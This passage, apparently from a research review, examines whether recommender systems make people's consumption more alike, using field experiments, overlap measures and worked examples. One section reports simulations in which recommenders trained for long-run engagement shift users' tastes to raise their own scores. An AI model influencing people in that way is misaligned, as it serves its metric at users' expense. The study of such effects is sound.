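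Second, the reported figures do not fit the formula. With Spotify's 13 podcast categories, the average cosine between listeners and their own group's mean cannot be below 1/√13, or 0.28, so intragroup diversity cannot exceed 0.72. The researchers must have used a somewhat different calculation or set of categories, so the direction of the change is more informative than its size.

The figures for individual podcasts are better evidence about overlap. The Gini coefficient for streams of the top 1,000 podcasts was 0.692 in the control group and 0.642 in the treatment group. For the same amount of listening, this suggests less overlap in the treatment group. The design would lead us to expect this, since control users of the same gender, age group and country all saw the same ten podcasts.

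### Why the retail and Spotify results differ

The retailer's and Spotify's results could conflict only because the experiments used different comparison conditions. The retailer compared recommendations with no recommendations, while Spotify compared personal recommendations with lists of popular podcasts. In Fleder and Hosanagar's simulation, the same collaborative filter made sales more concentrated than they were with no recommendations, but less concentrated than they were with a best-seller list. The Spotify result therefore does not show that podcast recommendations made people's listening less alike than it would have been without any recommendations.

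The systems also differed in how much data they had on each person. The suggestions in the retailer's panel depended mainly on the product on the page, and every first-time visitor to a page saw the same ones. About half of the visitors were new to the site, and most came only once during the experiment. Spotify could use a subscriber's whole music-listening history.

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* suggests that the choice of measure also matters, because the retail study looked at sales while the Spotify study looked at categories. This may help explain why the studies' findings on within-user diversity differ. It cannot explain their conflicting results for the whole population, because the Gini coefficient rose at the retailer and fell on Spotify.

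### A newer Netflix recommender against an older one

The largest of these experiments took place on Netflix between February and April 2025. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) compared 8,559,252 subscribers over 60 days. The control group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the treatment group received each improvement as Netflix released it. All the researchers worked for Netflix.

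They measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of every title's squared share. The HHI fell by 5.7% for recommendations and by 1.2% for plays. Viewing shifted from the top 5% of titles to moderately popular ones, and the least popular half hardly gained. According to the researchers, this happened because a recommender falls back on hits when it has too little data to match someone with a less popular title, and a better recommender needs less data.

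The HHI is closely related to overlap, because the popularity identity also depends on the squares of items' audiences. If each viewer counts once per title, then in a large population

average number of titles two users share ≈ (average titles per user)² × HHI

Subscribers with the newer system played 1.2% more distinct titles. If the HHI for viewers fell by 1.2%, as the HHI for plays did, the average pair would share about 1.2% more titles, since 1.012² × 0.988 ≈ 1.012. Their sets would have grown by the same proportion, so the volume effect would roughly cancel the product-mix effect of −1.2% and the Jaccard index would hardly change. This estimate is rough because Netflix counts every episode of a series as a play.

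Both groups received Netflix's recommendations, so the experiment measures the effect of improving a mature recommender, not whether the recommendations as a whole make subscribers' viewing more alike.

### MovieLens randomised the films

In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) point out another weakness of comparing personalised recommendations with a popularity list. Personalised items generally suit a user better than popular ones, so the user might have chosen more of them even without a recommendation. In their MovieLens experiment, they therefore compared films that the system had scored as equally suitable for the same person.

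For each user, the researchers took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and randomly divided them into three sets of 250, matched by predicted rating. The site could recommend films only from the first set. It showed users films from the second set in surveys, without recommending them, and held back the third. The analysis covers 1,006 people over about six months in 2021.

Users watched 1.2% of the films in the held-back set. Showing a film in a survey raised the chance of watching it by 0.2 percentage points, while recommending it raised the chance by 1.8 points, so recommendations did much more than make people aware of a film. When users were very unsure about a film, a recommendation also moved their expectations towards the site's predicted rating. This supports the earlier theoretical model's assumption that recommendations inform people.

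The results suggest how shared recommendations create overlap. Suppose a film suits two users equally and they decide independently whether to watch it. If the site recommends it to neither, each has a 1.2% chance of watching it, so the chance that both do is 0.012², or about 0.014%. If the site recommends it to both, each has a 3% chance, and the chance that both watch it rises to 0.03², or 0.09%, about six times as high.

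However, this does not measure the effect of the whole system on overlap. Everyone in the experiment received recommendations, and a recommended film may have replaced one from the held-back set. The design also made users' recommendations less alike than usual, because a film in the top 750 for two users had only a one in nine chance of being available to recommend to both.

### How to measure overlap in an experiment

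An experiment that randomly assigns users to a recommender or to no recommendations could measure overlap directly. With 1,000 users in each group, there are 499,500 pairs within each group and a million pairs with one member from each. The main result is the average overlap between users with the recommender minus the average overlap between users without it. Unlike the Gini coefficient, these averages do not systematically depend on group size, so the groups can differ in size.

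The mixed pairs show whether treated users are converging on items that other people already consume. In an invented example, everyone consumes two of 12 items. Half of the control group consumes each of two hits, and a tenth consumes each of the other items. One recommender raises the audience of each hit to 70% of treated users. Another raises the audience of each of two previously obscure items to 70%. In both cases, 6% of treated users consume each remaining item.

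| Average number of items a pair shares | More people consume the old hits | Two obscure items become hits |
|---|---|---|
| Two control users | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Two treated users | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| One of each | 0.76 | 0.25 |

Treated users become equally similar to one another under both recommenders. Under the first, they also have more in common with control users than control users have with each other, while under the second they have much less in common with control users. The first two rows alone do not show this difference.

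The researcher should report the averages both as they are and with set sizes equalised, to separate the volume effect from the product-mix effect. Choosing whom to include is harder, because a recommender can change who consumes anything at all. On Spotify, personalisation raised the number of people who played a podcast by 36%, so the listeners in the two groups were different kinds of people. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* defends its measure by arguing that attracting different listeners is part of the treatment's effect on the population. That is reasonable, but the result then does not show that the same people's listening became less alike.

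One solution is to select users by their activity before the experiment and keep all of them, including those who later consume nothing. If either user in a pair consumes nothing, the pair shares no items, so the average number of shared items is always defined, even when the Jaccard index is not.

### When one group's choices train the other group's recommender

Randomly assigned groups still influence each other if their recommenders learn from the same data. Suppose one recommender often recommends new songs and the other rarely does. Listeners in the first group discover a good new song, and their plays enter the shared training data. The second recommender then starts suggesting the song to its users. The groups become more alike, so the experiment understates the difference between the two systems.

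Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) call this symbiosis bias in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*. They found evidence of it in a test on a large live service, where some countries received a recommender that favoured recent content. Untreated countries that had shared more content with the treated countries before the test engaged more with the boosted content during it.

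The retailer's control group avoided contamination because it saw no recommendations. But the two filters learned from the whole site, where most visitors in the experiment were choosing without recommendations. The feedback loop was probably weaker than it would be if every customer saw them, so the experiment may understate the long-run effect on concentration. Spotify fixed its lists before the experiment, which prevented contamination but also removed the feedback loop. On Netflix, most subscribers outside the experiment used the newer system. If the older system kept learning from new viewing data, it may have benefited from their choices.

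Brennan and colleagues compare three designs that reduce the bias. Each has a drawback for measuring overlap:

| Design | How it works | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Separate training data | Each recommender learns only from its own group | Less data can make recommendations worse, especially for a smaller group |
| Cluster randomisation | Similar users go into the same group together | Users in a cluster are already alike, and there are fewer independent units to compare |
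| Separate users and items | Each group can consume only its own part of the catalogue | Mixed pairs share nothing, and a smaller catalogue raises overlap by chance |

The last drawback can be large, because halving the catalogue doubles the number of items that two people share by chance. Separate training data seems the best choice for an overlap test if the groups are large and equal in size. The service can leave its remaining users out of both groups.

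Testing the two conditions on the same users at different times is also a problem, because a recommender can retain what it learned in the first period. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that promoted clips of celebrities telling people to go to bed. Late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign week, and engagement stayed higher for several weeks after the promotion ended. The researchers conclude that the campaign had taught the recommender which users liked celebrity videos. An overlap test that switched recommendations off after such a period and then back on would need to reset what the system had learned, so that the first period did not affect the second.

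## When overlap above the oracle level is a harm

Overlap can rise because a recommender helps people with similar tastes find the same good items, or because it steers people with different tastes towards the same poor ones. Aridor and colleagues use the oracle to tell these cases apart, and in their model "some amount of homogenization is optimal".

This suggests that overlap is harmful only when it exceeds the level that users' own tastes would produce. Suppose each item has a fixed value to each user, these values add up, and everyone consumes the same number of items. Then no user can do better than the oracle's choices. If overlap is above the oracle level, at least some users must be consuming items the oracle would not have chosen for them, and those items are worth less to them unless there are exact ties. By the same reasoning, overlap below the oracle level also indicates a loss.

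### Two services with the same rise in overlap

Suppose two film services, Lantern and Harbour, each have two subscribers who watch three films a month.

Lantern's two subscribers have the same tastes and would value films A, B and C at 10 points each and any other film at 6. When they choose alone, neither watches A, B or C, and they have no films in common. The recommender gets both to watch A and B, and each still watches one of the films they chose alone.

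Harbour's two subscribers have mostly different tastes. Both would value film D at 10 and film E at 4. Each also has two personal favourites worth 10 and values everything else at 6 or less. When they choose alone, each watches both favourites and a film worth 6, and they have no films in common. With the recommender, both watch D, E and one of their own favourites.

| | Lantern: Jaccard index | Lantern: points per subscriber | Harbour: Jaccard index | Harbour: points per subscriber |
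|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | 0 | 18 | 0 | 26 |
| Recommendation | 0.5 | 26 | 0.5 | 24 |
| Oracle | 1 | 30 | 0.2 | 30 |

The index rises from 0 to 0.5 on both services, but Lantern's subscribers gain 8 points each while Harbour's lose 2. An analyst with only the viewing records could not tell which service had helped its users.

Harbour's recommender did some good by suggesting D, and the damage came from E. If E were worth 9 points instead of 4, each subscriber would get 29 points, more than when choosing alone, but the index would still be 0.3 above the oracle level. Overlap above the oracle level therefore shows that users could have done better, but not how much better, or whether they would have been better off without the system. In Aridor and colleagues' model, users with recommendations had the most overlap and still did better than unaided users, whereas some of Chaney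 and colleagues' retrained recommenders served users worse than random lists.

### When similar items lose value

The rule assumes that the total value a user gets is the sum of the values of the different items they consume. In the model, repeating an item adds nothing, but a new item adds its full value even if it is similar to earlier ones. In practice, most people would enjoy a tenth superhero film less than the first.

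Suppose Ines values three jazz albums at 10, 9 and 8, Tom values three metal albums the same way, and both value one pop album at 7. If each plays three albums, the oracle selects only jazz for Ines and only metal for Tom, so their index is 0. Now suppose a second album in the same genre is worth 2 points less than it would be on its own, and a third 4 points less. The third jazz album is then worth only 4 to Ines, so she would do better with the pop album, and so would Tom. Their best choices now give an index of 0.2. A recommender that suggested the pop album to both would appear to cause excess overlap, even though the album was among the best choices for each of them.

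The simple oracle can also understate excess overlap. If Ines and Tom loved the same three jazz albums and differed only in their second-favourite genre, satiation would lower the best level of overlap from 1 to 0.5, but the simple oracle would still put it at 1.

Peng, Raghavan and colleagues (2024), in *Reconciling the Accuracy-Diversity Trade-off in Recommendations*, give another reason to doubt lists made up of a user's individually best items. People can use only a few of the items they see, so what matters is whether the list contains something they want at that moment. In one example, a user is in the mood for comedy 80% of the time and action 20% of the time. If the user likes half the films in whichever genre they want, two possible lists of ten films compare as follows:

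| List | Expected share of films the user likes | Chance that the user likes at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Ten comedies | 40% | 80% |
| Six comedies and four action films | 28% | 97.5% |

The all-comedy list is more accurate, but the mixed list is better for someone who will watch one film. With these numbers, the best list of any length has two more comedies than action films, so a list of 100 would have 51 comedies and 49 action films. Peng and colleagues prove that if films in all genres are equally likely to please, the genres' shares become equal as lists grow. Otherwise, less reliable genres get more space. They use this to explain why shops give more room to ice cream than to milk, although customers buy milk more often.

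The result concerns the variety of one user's list, and it depends on the system not knowing the user's mood. An oracle that knew the mood could suggest one suitable film. The result still affects how to judge real systems, because good lists may look more alike than the users' tastes do. For example, someone who wants comedy nine times in ten and someone who wants it six times in ten should both get long lists split almost evenly between the genres.

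This matters less when people consume most of what they see. In one experiment by Peng and colleagues, users wanted one genre 70% of the time and another 30%, and both genres had equally good items. The best list of ten items had six from the favourite genre if the user would consume one item, but all ten if the user would consume up to five.

### Films and books that people want to share

The oracle also assigns each item the value it would have if nobody else consumed it. *Solidarity in Consumption* (Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit, 2000) defines solidarity goods as those that become more valuable as more people enjoy them. Its examples include popular films, best-selling novels and the Super Bowl. Someone may enjoy a rented film more because they know others are watching it too, even if they aren't watching together.

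Suppose 1,000 people each have a different favourite series, worth 10 points to them. Another series is worth 8 points to everyone, plus one point for every 200 people who watch it. Nobody would choose to watch it alone, but it beats people's favourites once it has more than 400 viewers, and it is worth 13 points if everyone watches. The oracle would give each person their favourite, so the index would be 0. A recommender that got everyone to watch the shared series would raise the index to 1 and make everyone better off.

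Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit point out that people acting separately may fail to coordinate on such goods, but that once enough people have made the same choice, others may keep making it. They had in mind law and government helping people coordinate, but a recommender could also do this.

Other goods, such as a quiet holiday resort, lose value as more people enjoy them, so the best overlap for these may be below the oracle level. People may also consume what others do without enjoying it. Sunstein (2024) argues in *Goods that people buy but wish did not exist* that people sometimes buy things they dislike because going without would send the wrong signal to friends or colleagues. If everyone watches a series for this reason, they could all be worse off, even though each has a good reason to watch. The viewing records would look the same as those for a series that people love to share.

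Those who defend shared culture as a public good do not usually want more overlap of just any kind. Ferraro, Ferreira and colleagues (2023), in *Commonality in Recommender Systems*, draw on the principles of public broadcasters such as the BBC. They argue that citizens of a diverse democracy need common experiences, and that these should include work from outside the mainstream. Human editors would choose under-represented categories, such as films by women or from non-Western countries. The researchers then estimate the probability that every user becomes familiar with a category:

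commonality = familiarity of user 1 × familiarity of user 2 × … × familiarity of the last user

A user's familiarity is the share of the category they can expect to see before they stop scrolling, and commonality here is the product of the two users' familiarities. Suppose a category contains ten films. If both users see the same five Hollywood hits from outside the category, their Jaccard overlap is 1 but commonality is 0. If one sees five films from the category and the other sees the remaining five, their overlap is 0 but commonality is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A platform could therefore raise mean Jaccard overlap without increasing the kind of shared culture that Ferraro and colleagues want.

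### Creators who lose their audience

Some people object to lost variety even when each user is satisfied. Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences*, list harms to creators when recommenders favour popular items. Creators outside the mainstream lose plays and income, women artists remain under-represented, and some creators may change their work to suit the algorithm.

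When total consumption stays the same, the audience one creator loses goes to other creators. The argument for harm is stronger if niche creators give up, because their fans then lose too. *Decoupled Recommender Systems* (2025) reports a simulation in which niche consumers and the only niche provider had much lower utility than their mainstream counterparts. In an example in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026), a creator whose work one group of users especially values is likely to leave the platform for lack of exposure. Guaranteeing every creator some exposure can prevent this, but it also gives exposure to a creator whose poor work no group prefers.

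Even an oracle might not keep a niche creator in business. Suppose 90 of 100 users prefer a mainstream creator, ten prefer a niche one, and each user follows only their favourite. The mean Jaccard index is about 0.82. If the niche creator needs 20 followers to make a living, they will leave, and all 100 users will follow the mainstream creator. The index then rises to 1, as does the oracle level for the smaller catalogue. Excess overlap is zero both before and after the niche creator leaves, although ten users have lost their favourite creator.

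Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Recommendations and Competition*, find that recommenders can increase market concentration and raise prices, but can also match shoppers with products that suit them better. In a review of the economic research, Calzolari, Pastorello and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence recommendations*, likewise weigh the benefits to users against the risks of concentration and less diverse content. Better recommenders may reduce the harm to some producers. Aridor and colleagues conclude from the Netflix experiment that moderately popular titles become a better investment as recommenders improve, though the least popular half gained little.

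A group can have a shared culture and still watch a wide variety of films, but mean overlap doesn't show whether it does. Suppose 100 people each watch 20 films a year. If everyone watches the same five films and 15 that nobody else watches, the mean Jaccard index is 5/35, or 0.14, and the group watches 1,505 different films. If everyone instead picks 20 films at random from the same 80, pairs also share five on average and the mean index is again about 0.14, but the group watches at most 80 different films. Someone who cares about both common experiences and a living for niche film-makers would much prefer the first case.

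### When recommendations change tastes

If recommendations change what people like, the oracle level changes too. Suppose a year of pop recommendations turns a jazz fan and a metal fan into pop fans. An oracle based on their new tastes would give them the same albums, so none of their overlap would be excess, whereas all of it would be excess under an oracle based on their old tastes.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, show how much the choice of tastes can matter. They simulated users whose tastes shift in response to what they see, and trained some recommenders to maximise immediate engagement and others to maximise it over the long run. They then scored the items users chose by three sets of tastes:

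| Recommender's goal | Tastes it produced | Initial tastes | Tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run engagement with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender trained only for long-run engagement scores best when judged by the tastes it produced and worst when judged by the other two sets of tastes. The researchers deliberately made some tastes easier to satisfy, so that shifting users towards them would increase engagement. The results therefore show that this can happen, but not how often it does.

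Judging a system by users' initial tastes would prevent it from earning credit for changing them, but would also count a welcome new interest as a harm. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight ways of deciding which tastes should count. Each either rewards undesirable influence or is so cautious that the system may do nothing useful. In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but would want to if exposure turned him into a believer. No policy is best by both his initial preferences and the ones he would acquire, and the researchers suspect that there may be no definitive answer when tastes change.

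However, people can change what they consume without changing their tastes. Aridor and colleagues suggest that people whose preferences seem to broaden may just have learned more about what they would enjoy, which would leave the oracle level unchanged. Someone who starts playing pop after a recommendation may have discovered an existing taste or acquired a new one, and researchers cannot tell which from listening records alone.

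### What can stand in for the oracle

On a real platform, nobody, including the users, knows how much each user would enjoy every item. Past choices are a poor guide if the system influenced them. In *Do recommender systems benefit users?*, Yeung (2015) simulated 2,000 users with known tastes. When users rarely chose for themselves, the recommendations matched their tastes no better than chance. Yet a standard test, which hides some past purchases and checks whether the system can predict them, gave a high score because the purchases had largely followed the system's suggestions. In an oracle built from such records, overlap that the system had caused would count as shared taste. Schirmer and colleagues face the same difficulty when they estimate people's preference for popular or niche music from past listening.

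Researchers have several partial substitutes:

| Substitute | What it can stand in for | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Random recommender | Roughly how tastes develop when no system steers them | What people would find by searching, or what would suit them best |
| Zero adoption in a simulation | Choices without recommendations, under an assumed rule | Whether real people choose that way, or what they would value most |
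| Control group without recommendations | What real people choose without the system | Which items they would have loved but never found |
| Users' ratings after consumption | The value of items they tried | The value of items they did not try |

Carroll and colleagues would like to know how tastes would develop in someone who could take in the whole catalogue and choose freely from it. No such person exists, so they use random recommendations as an approximation. But random lists also affect people, who may form a poor impression of what is available.

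A control group avoids assumptions about how people choose, but years of earlier recommendations may have shaped its members' tastes. Aridor and colleagues propose asking users what they expect to think of items they have not tried. The answers could help predict what people would choose unaided, but they would not reveal the oracle's choices, because expectations can be wrong.

Ratings after consumption come closest to measuring value, but people rate only what they have chosen to try. In the Netflix experiment, users with the newer recommender gave 0.57% more positive ratings and watched 1.3% more titles for at least half an hour or to the end. Yet the share of titles they rated positively fell slightly. Aridor and colleagues suggest the extra titles may have been ones users liked less and would otherwise have skipped. An analyst who looked only at the average rating could mistake this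 decline for harm.

An experiment that records both overlap and ratings can still provide useful evidence. If overlap rises and users value the newly shared items more than what the control group consumed instead, the system has probably helped them, as Lantern did. Overlap could still be above the oracle level, because Harbour would also pass this test if film E were worth 9 points. To estimate the oracle level, researchers would need to have people try randomly chosen items, including many that neither the people nor the recommender would have picked, and ask how much they enjoyed them.
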